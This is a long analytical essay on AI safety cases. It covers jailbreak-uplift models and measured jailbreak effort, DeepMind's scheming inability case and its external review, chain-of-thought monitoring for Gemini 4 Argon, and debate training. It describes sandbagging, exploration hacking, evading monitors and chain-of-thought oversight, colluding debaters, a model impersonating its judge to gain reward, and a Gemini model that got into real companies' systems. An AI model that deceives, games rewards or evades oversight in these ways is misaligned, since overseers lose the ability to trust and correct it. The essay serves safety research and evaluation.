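Clymer and colleagues describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. The assumption of a fixed number of attempts looks like one of the harder ones to correct. The same $a$ appears in every scenario, so the model leaves out people who would try only because an assistant had made the attack look feasible. Using a larger $a$ would raise the baseline as well, so the model would need a different $a$ for each scenario.

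### Responding within a month

Far more people attack a model after release than before it, and they share what they find. The developer in the example therefore adopts three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release, with access to any jailbreaks circulating online or for sale. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

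The month is an arbitrary placeholder. To check whether a month would be fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that appears on a chosen date and defeats every safeguard. Novices start their attempts at random times. Once the jailbreak appears, each novice progresses as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant, starting from whatever chance of success they had already reached. The risk climbs gradually because attempts take a long time. With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold.

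That leaves two months to spare, but the two periods may not start together. The simulation's period starts when the jailbreak appears, while the month allowed by the correction claim (C2.1) starts when the developer identifies the rising risk. In a footnote, the month also includes the time taken to notice the problem, which doesn't match the claim's wording. If misusers kept a jailbreak to themselves for ten weeks, the developer could respond within a month of identifying the risk and still be too late.

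The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak has been in the news.

The argument fails altogether for fast attacks. The uplift model assumes that a novice needs at least two weeks to succeed, which may be reasonable for a biological weapon, but cyberattacks can be much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day for the Zero Energy simulation, so a misuser with a working jailbreak could probably finish well within the month. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

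Someone other than the developer can also restrict access to a model. Forkast reports that the US government disabled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over jailbreaks and lifted the controls on 1 July.

### How long safeguards have withstood expert testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the time needed to find them had risen sharply. For biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, it differed by a factor of about 40 between two models released six months apart. The Decoder covers a later test of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6.

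The nonprofit FAR.AI measures cost instead of time. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimates how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives more exact figures, based on 1,500 attacks per model.

| Tester | Model | Area | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
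|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | earlier of two models | biological | 10 minutes |
| AISI | later of two models | biological | over 7 hours |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | cyber | 6 hours |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 | cyber | often within hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 | several | about $58 |
| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | several | about $278 |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | several | none found; over $14,200 |

GPT-5.6 appears twice, with seemingly opposite results from different kinds of tests. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques, while AISI's experts developed their own attacks and had help that no real attacker would get. OpenAI let AISI read its safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. By launch, before FAR.AI published its results, OpenAI had also worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI reported.

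AISI's result is the safer one to use in a safety case, because the case depends on testers being at least as good as the misusers. AISI's result probably greatly understates the effort a novice working alone would need. FAR.AI's result shows only that one kind of search failed, and even its $14,200 is less than half of the novice's $30,000 budget.

These figures measure the effort to find one universal jailbreak, not the $E(r)$ that the uplift model needs. The uplift also depends on how long that jailbreak keeps working. Seven hours is roughly one working day. If the novice in the invented example above had to spend that day only once, the uplift would fall from 90 deaths a year to 89, so the safeguards would be almost worthless. If the developer fixed each jailbreak so quickly that the novice needed a new one for every request, and each took a day to find, the uplift would fall to 40. This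 is still well above the threshold, but it suggests that rapid patching and bans matter much more in this kind of case than the time to the first jailbreak.

Patching has limits too. OpenAI reports that AISI expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to those already fixed. The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, which supports the simulation's assumption that a jailbroken assistant is as useful as an unprotected one.

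Two further findings make it harder to use expert hours as a cautious estimate for novices. The 10-minute result came from a publicly known weakness, and FAR.AI says anyone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks online in about fifteen minutes, so a novice could copy an expert's work without having the expert's skill. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human work may no longer be the right measure of attack effort.

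The results also don't transfer between models or topics. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says jailbreaking takes around 30 minutes for some developers' latest models and around five hours for others. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was often much easier to get models to answer requests outside biology, and that more capable models weren't reliably better protected. It says this is because the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

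Safeguards have improved since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would need about 12 tries on average, instead of between two and three, if every try were independent. Tries aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures, and a refusal rate doesn't measure how long each try takes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The framework might eventually make such results easier to compare.

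OpenAI relies on much the same reasoning as the 2025 case. It expects that someone seeking a biological weapon would need repeated help over many steps, and that refusals, blocks and bans would therefore create "meaningful friction". But its full argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra is in an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI publishes only a summary of that report, so outsiders can't check the whole argument.

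### Resale, fine-tuning and open weights

The case covers one developer offering a model through its own servers, with safeguards that nobody else can remove. To support this last condition (C3), Clymer and colleagues offer the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This evidence is thin because many people have a motive to steal a leading model's weights. A real case would need a full argument about security.

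*Resale* weakens the safeguards that depend on identifying the user. If a company builds a product on the model, the developer's classifiers can still check every request, but the account belongs to the company. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person. Without identifiers, the developer may have to choose between cutting off the whole product and taking no action against the misuser. A banned misuser might also need only a new account with the reseller, which could be far easier to get than one with the developer. The developer's estimate of the time lost to bans would then be too high, even if its red team had accurately measured the delay for people using the developer's own accounts. NIST, the US standards institute, focuses its draft misuse guidance on the original developer but notes that others in the supply chain also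 have a role in managing the risk.

*Fine-tuning* by customers changes the model, so the red team will have tested a different model from the one the customer uses. The UK AI Security Institute warns that access to fine-tuning may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. If the developer still hosts the model, it can keep its classifiers and bans, and part of the case may still hold. But it would have to repeat the red-team test on models fine-tuned to remove refusals.

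A similar problem arises when a developer offers several levels of access. OpenAI gives verified security researchers and biologists a more permissive version of its safeguards. A misuser could try to get into one of these programmes or take over a member's account, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model. The relevant measure is then the effort required by the easiest route, which may not involve a jailbreak.

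The case loses its basis if the model is released openly, because users can then remove the safeguards and, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, the developer can't patch the copies. In the invented example, the harm from uplift would return to nearly 90 deaths a year.

A developer who wants to publish the weights of a dangerous model therefore needs a different argument. Clymer and colleagues mention one but leave it out of their case: the model might strengthen society's defences enough to offset the misuse, for example by helping to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. The uplift model could still be used for this argument, with a lower $D$ or lower chances of success in place of a high $E(r)$. But the evidence would have to come from infrastructure operators, since a red team attacking the model can't measure how quickly operators fix their systems.

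## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case and its outside review

The misuse case depends partly on the claim that the model won't do serious harm by itself, but gives little argument for it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind tried to establish a similar claim for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its safety case concerns *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the model's developers did not intend. Unlike the templates, it contains results from a real model. In April 2026, outside reviewers published a long review that tried to find flaws in it.

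### The 2024 outline

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, had already sketched how a developer might argue about scheming. They break the risk into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

The risk is low if any one factor is close to zero, so a developer can choose which factor to argue about. Balesni and colleagues propose three main arguments:

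- *Scheming inability:* the model doesn't understand its situation, or reason about it, well enough to scheme.
- *Harm inability:* the model couldn't cause the harm even if nobody tried to stop it.
- *Harm control:* the developer's restrictions would stop the model even if it tried to get round them.

The middle factor requires an alignment argument, which they considered too immature in 2024 to be the core of a safety case. They also thought the strongest models were already close to being capable of the reasoning that the first argument rules out.

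Balesni and colleagues point out that a scheming model could do damage before its public release. For example, a model that helps build its successor could tamper with the successor's training data. DeepMind's case therefore covers use of the model inside the company.

### The argument in logical form

DeepMind's case appears in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025). *Stealth* is the ability to get round human oversight without anyone noticing. *Situational awareness* is knowledge of what one is and where one is running, and the ability to use that knowledge. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the three threats DeepMind had in mind: sabotage of code, of research and of people's decisions.

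The argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth ($S$) and basic situational awareness ($A$) to cause severe harm ($H$). The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. So it can't cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned:

$$H \rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \therefore\ \neg H$$

The second premise is equivalent to $\neg(S \wedge A)$, so the conclusion follows by modus tollens. Since the inference is valid, the argument depends on whether the premises are true.

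DeepMind supports the stealth half of the first premise by comparing the model with an employee. Ordinary company oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employers, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. DeepMind supports the awareness half by appealing to expert consensus, while the second premise depends on tests.

The words "at least one" in the second premise make DeepMind's case much easier to support. If someone is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks awareness, and the two judgements are independent, they can be 99% confident that it lacks at least one. But the judgements probably aren't independent, because a model that recognised the tests and failed them on purpose would fail both sets for the same reason. If there were a 5% chance that the model had both abilities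 and was hiding them, confidence could not exceed 95%, however many tests the model failed.

In the terms of the 2024 outline, this is a scheming inability argument with some harm control mixed in, because it also depends on DeepMind's oversight. A model needs stealth only because someone is watching it, so the threshold in the first premise depends on how closely the model is watched. If DeepMind relaxed its oversight, the case could fail without any change in the model.

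### Sixteen tests

DeepMind tested the two abilities separately. Google ran the same tests on Gemini 3 Pro later in 2025.

| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 5 | 11 |
| Abilities measured | hiding traces, evading a monitor, long-range rule-breaking, responding to patterns of oversight, influencing a person's decision | mainly finding and lifting restrictions in the model's own set-up |
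| Yardstick | human scores | a pass rate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | weak on the most demanding covert tasks | didn't reliably show the ability |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 of 4 solved | 3 of 11 solved |

Google says that it used all five stealth tests on Gemini 3 Pro, but gives the score out of four.

The human baselines are poor. DeepMind describes them as few and noisy, and advises taking them "with a pinch of salt". This matters because "top human-level" is a comparison with people. A low baseline isn't necessarily a problem, since a model that does worse than ordinary volunteers is presumably also worse than the most skilled humans. The small number of people is more worrying, because a few scores can be too high by chance and make the model look less capable than it is. DeepMind also calls its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

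### How the reviewers worked

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their outside review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used the Assurance 2.0 method, which Bloomfield helped to develop. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counteract the bias of authors who want their own case to succeed.

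The reviewers worked from published documents and had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. They commend DeepMind for publishing its argument and its tests, and say the case is more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model.

DeepMind expected its case to hold for four months, so a three-month review would take up most of that time even if it started on the first day. The review came out eleven months after the case, when Google had already released Gemini 3 Pro. That was much too late to affect any decision about the model it discusses, though the review could still improve the next case.

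### Five gaps in the scope

The reviewers first tried to find out which decision the case supported. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that it mattered to the release. But DeepMind's safety framework describes its whole approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers couldn't tell, so they judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision.

That choice makes the review harsher. The reviewers found no hazard log or numerical risk targets, but nobody would expect either in a research paper. Google's later report on Gemini 3 Pro somewhat supports the milder reading, since it states that no explicit criteria for accepting risk apply to these tests. The objections to the premises and the evidence hold on either reading.

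The second gap is that DeepMind's case doesn't define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers couldn't assess the claim without a definition, so they drew on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale to define severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

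It is also unclear what counts as the system. In practice, a model at work inside a company comes with software that assembles its prompts, a memory, tools, access permissions, monitors and people. The reviewers drew up a model of this arrangement with eleven components, and found that DeepMind's tests cover only one of them, the language model itself. The others can make up for abilities that the model lacks. A prompt can simply tell the model where it is running, and a memory can accumulate such facts over many sessions. A chain of steps that each look harmless can also do harm without any single step setting off an alarm. (This matters even more to a customer who builds the model into its own product, as in the RobotCorp trial discussed later.)

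Fourth, DeepMind limits the case to "internal deployment" but doesn't say whether that means DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. This matters because Google's engineers maintain Android and Chrome, each with billions of users. The case also doesn't say which teams may use the model, what they may use it for, or who checks the results. Without those facts, nobody can tell whether the oversight in the first premise exists.

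The last gap concerns how long the case holds. The four months apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro's "immediate successors", but DeepMind gives no measurable sign that would end the case early. This matters because, as the reviewers point out, developers are working hard to improve the relevant abilities, planning and awareness of context, to make models more useful.

Beyond these five gaps, the top-level claim is broader than the argument. DeepMind's text is about severe harm *through scheming*, but the claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood DeepMind to intend the broader claim. The reasoning is that ordinary oversight will catch a misaligned model that doesn't hide what it is doing. So the first premise has to cover open misbehaviour and honest-looking mistakes as well as scheming.

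### Severe harm without stealth

The first premise looks like the weaker of the two. DeepMind cites two works as evidence of "expert consensus" on situational awareness. The reviewers read the first, an essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, as showing that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but not how much. The second, by Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that need no awareness, such as reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Such failures are a problem for the broader claim in the diagram, but not much of one for a claim about scheming, since a model can hardly hide from overseers it doesn't know about.

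DeepMind gives even less evidence for its claim that humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm. Its diagram cites "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph with the comparison to employees. That paragraph makes an exception for the most skilled people, which the diagram leaves out. DeepMind needs the exception because without it, the claim would imply that even top human-level stealth isn't enough to cause severe harm.

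The reviewers offer two main counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The reviewers argue that both events resulted from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls, and neither required any skill at deception.

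These examples are weaker than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so by their definition it wasn't severe harm. CrowdStrike's outage passes that threshold, but it might not pass DeepMind's, since a costly outage doesn't obviously "significantly harm humanity". Both were also accidents, so they show that oversight can miss a mistake, while DeepMind's comparison is with employees trying to sabotage the company.

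They still show that a very harmful change can get through ordinary checks when nobody is hiding anything. A saboteur who could write such a change would only have to make it look like an honest mistake, which probably takes much less than top human-level stealth. Finding a change that does enormous damage would be difficult, since most faulty updates don't, but that depends on technical skill, which neither of DeepMind's test suites was meant to measure. So the CrowdStrike example is strong evidence against the first premise as a general rule, but much weaker evidence against the practical conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't have caused a disaster.

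An appendix to the review briefly mentions a better example. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion, far more than $1 billion, after one of its traders deliberately hid unauthorised positions from the bank's controls. DeepMind could answer that the trader was one of the few people skilled enough to evade oversight, but nobody could check that answer without a definition of "top human-level".

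### Models compared with employees

The reviewers also wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that a safety case has failed to establish its conclusion. They are not arguments that the harm will happen. One counter-case is that human oversight might not work on models even if it worked on employees, because a model acts faster than a person and can produce more code than anyone has time to read. Many copies of a model may also share the same fault. Companies have an economic incentive to check less, and people tend to trust a system more the longer it appears to work.

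The best evidence here comes from DeepMind's own tests. In the decision test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. This result bears on oversight more directly than accidents at other companies do, because it involves actual models and the people supposed to check them. But it still comes from a test, and doesn't show how trained reviewers would do with the time and tools DeepMind could give them.

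Oversight may also get worse over time. Google uses Gemini models to write and review code, possibly including code for the monitors and tests used on later models. A misaligned model could introduce small weaknesses that its successor exploits. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising.

Some of their routes to harm need neither stealth nor awareness. In one, a researcher sets up a test environment badly and gives an agent real passwords and an open internet connection. Something similar happened in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. A fault in an outside company's test let a Gemini model get into three real companies' systems, although Google says the model stopped each time.

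### What the test scores support

For the second premise, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They graded the support on a scale from "strong" down to "disconfirmation" and decided against numbers because the inputs would be too subjective.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks measure the ability that matters | moderate | weak |
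| The model did badly on the tasks | moderate | moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | weak | weak |

A clear failure on a test can be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the ability always fails, but a model with it also fails half the time because it gives up too early or uses its tools badly. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the model lacks the ability should be only 67% confident after seeing it fail.

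More tests help only if they are different enough. Eleven independent failures of this kind would raise the odds by a factor of $2^{11}$, or about 2,000. But the reviewers found that nine of the eleven awareness tests measure essentially the same ability, which leaves about three distinct tests. Three failures raise the odds by a factor of $2^3 = 8$, for a confidence of 89%. That is useful evidence, but it is much weaker than the "almost certainly incapable" in DeepMind's abstract.

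In the reviewers' judgement, only the stealth suite's tests of hiding traces and evading a monitor meaningfully support DeepMind's claim. The test of long-range rule-breaking is ambiguous because a model could fail it through bad planning. The remaining two tests count weakly against the claim.

In a second counter-case, the reviewers argue that DeepMind relies too heavily on tests like these. Their most serious point is about sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledges that a model might underperform on purpose, but the reviewers found no attempt to rule this out. In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues at least recommend fine-tuning the model to address this. DeepMind can't answer that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too unsophisticated to recognise a test, because the tests were supposed to help show that.

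The reviewers go further and say that tests of a system whose inner workings nobody understands can never be enough. Safety engineers typically want the probability of a severe failure to be around one in a billion. Showing that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion trials without a failure, since $\ln(20)/10^{-9} \approx 3 \times 10^9$. This fairly describes how far AI testing is from aviation standards. It is less useful as a criticism of DeepMind's case in particular, because no safety case for a frontier model could meet that standard, whatever its quality.

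### Evidence about the developer

The last counter-case is that DeepMind considers only the model, not the organisation around it. The reviewers list four ways a case built only on test results can fail. The company might deploy a slightly different version of the model from the one it tested. The testing software might be faulty, or a model with access to it might have altered it. Managers under commercial pressure might weaken oversight. Staff might lack the training or safety culture to notice problems.

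Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general. It applies especially here because the first premise is about the organisation. DeepMind needs its reviewers and managers to behave in a certain way, and none of its sixteen tests measures whether they do.

DeepMind had seen many of these problems itself. The review lists 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already stated ten of them. On the first premise, it had acknowledged that:

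- a model might have some other superhuman ability, for instance in coding, that lets it cause harm without alerting anyone
- a model might act too fast for its overseers
- models might get more opportunities to do harm than employees do, and so need less stealth
- companies might oversee models less closely than people, especially when models produce large volumes of code
- economic pressure might stop a developer from using strong enough oversight

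The other five concern the tests. Both suites might be too hard or too specific, both sets of results might understate what the model can do, and the human baselines are weak.

DeepMind answers that these defeaters are important but that the case should still hold in the near future. This was probably true for a model of early 2025, since Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed to be much better at long, complicated tasks for the case to fail. But the argument doesn't include this judgement about the model's general ability as a premise. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimates the remaining risk nor explains why it is acceptable. The review includes no response from DeepMind to this or its other findings.

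### Google's argument for Gemini 4 Argon

By October 2026, Google could no longer rely on the second premise for its strongest model. In the summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it cannot rule out that the model, without mitigations, is approaching the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Google describes that threshold as indicating a potential to undermine or evade human oversight. This is weaker than saying the model has reached the threshold, but an inability argument needs a clear margin below it, and Google doesn't claim one.

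Instead, Google argues from oversight and from the model's behaviour. It monitors the model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, and has a team to respond to alerts. The report also assesses the model's alignment and the overall risk of losing control of the model, and separately discusses the key assumptions behind that risk assessment. Google has thus moved from the first factor in the 2024 outline to the other two.

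At launch, Google gave the model only to trusted cyber defenders. It said that before a wider release it needed to strengthen four kinds of safeguard, including monitoring for misalignment and the security of test environments (Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*).

The new argument addresses some of the review's objections. Google now describes and assesses oversight, which was a background assumption in 2025. It also examined how far it has automated its own AI research, and found that some parts are becoming automated but humans remain involved. This is relevant to the reviewers' worry about models weakening the checks on their successors, although "involved" could mean anything from close inspection to quick approval.

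Google has given up the simple structure of its 2025 case, in which anyone could see which premise would fail first and what result would make it fail. The new argument is an overall assessment that weighs many findings together. Mowshowitz argues that this approach works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if it doesn't, so the reviewers' counter-case about the organisation matters more for the new argument than it did for the old one.

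The argument also depends heavily on the chain of thought, which Google considers one of its most effective monitoring tools. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Gemini 4 Argon can often get past this monitoring when it has a reason to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This loss of performance gives some protection against ambitious sabotage, but less against easy sabotage.

Training a model directly on its chain of thought could also make the chain of thought useless for monitoring. Google therefore avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Mowshowitz thinks training hasn't meaningfully degraded chain-of-thought monitoring so far, but that such monitoring is getting harder anyway, partly because models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

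Mowshowitz judges Gemini 4 Argon relatively well aligned on everyday measures, such as making things up less than a third as often as an earlier Gemini model did. These measures reveal little about scheming, though, and Mowshowitz notes that the model is also much more likely than its predecessors to recognise when it is being tested, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. In 2026, a model that recognises a test could hide a bad intention by behaving well. This takes less effort than failing on purpose to hide an ability, as a model could have done in 2025, because its developers trained it to behave well.

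## The debate-based alignment sketch (2025)

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) base their alignment argument mainly on how the developer trains the model, rather than on tests the model might recognise. They argue that with the right kind of reward and enough training, a model will give correct answers because no other strategy earns more reward. The sketch describes a hypothetical system and contains no test results.

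### Training by debate

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Once the model is better at a task than the people scoring it, they may reward answers that only look right. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two copies of a model argue over an answer, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which copy wins the reward.

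Debate could work because a narrow dispute is easier to judge than a whole answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent says one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces through the function, the opponent disputes one step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a software library is installed. The judge can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

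The debate is there to produce the training signal. In Google DeepMind's version, the developer keeps only the first debater's opening answer once training is over, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the scoring.)

### The research assistant and the four claims

The system in the sketch is slightly better than humans at AI research and works inside the company that built it. One copy advises staff but can't run code. Another copy, the agent, works in an offline data centre on problems that would take a person 5 to 15 days. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage research, for example by faking results. The sketch covers only the agent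 and leaves the adviser, which might manipulate staff, to a separate argument.

Buhl and colleagues make four main claims:

- **C2.1:** training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- **C2.2:** an agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- **C2.3:** the error rate stays below a limit, $\varepsilon$, during deployment.
- **C1.2:** an agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

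The debate-based alignment sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so even an innocent mistake counts as a failure of honesty. It describes its argument as "not strong with current techniques" and serves mainly to identify the missing research.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

In C2.1, playing well means reaching an approximate *global equilibrium*, where neither debater could do noticeably better with any other strategy. The developer would need a proof that models with realistic computing power can play this way, and evidence that training has levelled off. It would also have to rule out a local equilibrium, where a large change in strategy would help even though small ones don't.

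Levelling off is fairly easy to observe. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems by debate and matched earlier and later versions of the debaters against each other. They found little consistent improvement after about 40% of the training. But accuracy had settled below the level the model reached when trained on the true answers, and they don't know why.

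The largest gap in C2.1 is *exploration hacking*. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so a debater could keep a good counterargument out of its training by never using it. From outside, this could look as if training had finished. Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, but say nobody knows how to get robust ones.

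One proposed test is to keep training one debater while holding the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. But both debaters come from the same model, so the one still in training might be withholding the same arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win, and that misaligned models could easily collude. The developer therefore has to start with a model that isn't already misaligned enough to collude, and would need separate evidence of that.

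Exploration hacking is possible in practice. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues fine-tuned models to underperform on certain biology and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to restore the abilities, although the models still did well on related tasks. The researchers deliberately trained in this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that models do it on their own. Monitors could detect it, and fine-tuning on examples of good work quickly restored the abilities. Such fine-tuning would be harder to use with debate, which is meant for tasks where people can't reliably recognise good work.

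Buhl and colleagues list three other defeaters. Finding the right strategy might take impractically long (D5.1). The model might manipulate how training changes it (D5.2), though they think a slightly superhuman system couldn't do this. Training might also get stuck at a poor local equilibrium (D5.3). They call it "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main failure mode, and leave the box for evidence blank.

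Later work makes the first two of these look more serious. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts. It constructs cases in which opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. So training may never find a winning honest strategy, even when one exists.

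Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models, starting with Llama 3.2 1B, using the protocol intended in the sketch. The models settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies. Guan and Hou say this isn't merely a problem of scale, but their experiment can't show that, because they ran at most 100 rounds of training and updated one of the debaters only every fifth round, or at most 20 times.

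### Whether winning requires correct answers

C2.2 needs an indirect argument because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate, far too long to run in practice, in which the debaters follow every argument and counterargument to its end and consult a judge on each. They argue that a real debate gives nearly the same answers as the exhaustive debate, and that the exhaustive debate's answers are mostly true.

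The main threat to the first step is the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is infeasible. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and say that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one does but can't say which, and so loses.

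In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent (the estimator) gives a probability for each part of the argument instead of having to find the flaw. The prover earns a reward only by correctly identifying probabilities that are too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can spread its doubt over the ranges, and the prover can't show that any of the probabilities is wrong because it can't find the factors either.

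The sketch appeared before the proof that this protocol works, and left a place for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a proof in June 2025, but its main theorem contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and fixed. The corrected theorem says that in equilibrium the prover answers almost all questions correctly, under two conditions. The model must be able to answer every smaller question that its argument depends on, and the argument must be *stable*. If each smaller answer has at most a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, then

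$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\delta$$

where a small $\rho$ means a stable argument. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has $\rho = 4$. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold has $\rho = 100$ if the prover presents all the steps at once, because any single error breaks it.

This proof is the biggest improvement to the case since the sketch appeared, but the guaranteed reward for honesty can be very small. For an argument with $d$ levels, it is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/4,096 when $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$. The judge's final verdict, by comparison, can change the reward by up to 1. The theorem assumes the judge is correct, so a slight but consistent bias in a real judge could outweigh the guaranteed reward. Unstable arguments are less of a safety problem because the protocol is designed to reject them, although this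 means rejecting some correct arguments too.

The exhaustive debate might also reach false conclusions. Buhl and colleagues note that a debater could use a word in different senses within an argument (D5.5), and prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising, may be hard to defend step by step (D5.4). Human judges may have biases that nobody has noticed (D6.3).

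The sketch predicts that random errors by judges will average out over training, so it treats only systematic ones as a problem. But Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases even a few wrong verdicts cause many wrong answers. If a learner would make $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, $k$ wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to $dk$. With $d = 10$, wrong verdicts in 1% of debates could mean wrong answers in something like 10%. This is a worst case in which the wrong verdicts fall wherever they do most damage, so it applies more to systematic errors than to random ones.

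The best experimental support for C2.2 comes from Kenton and colleagues. When they trained a model directly on the verdicts of a weaker judge model, it learned to fool the judge, for instance by impersonating it in inserted comments. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. Even a model told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly, presumably because that was the easier way to win.

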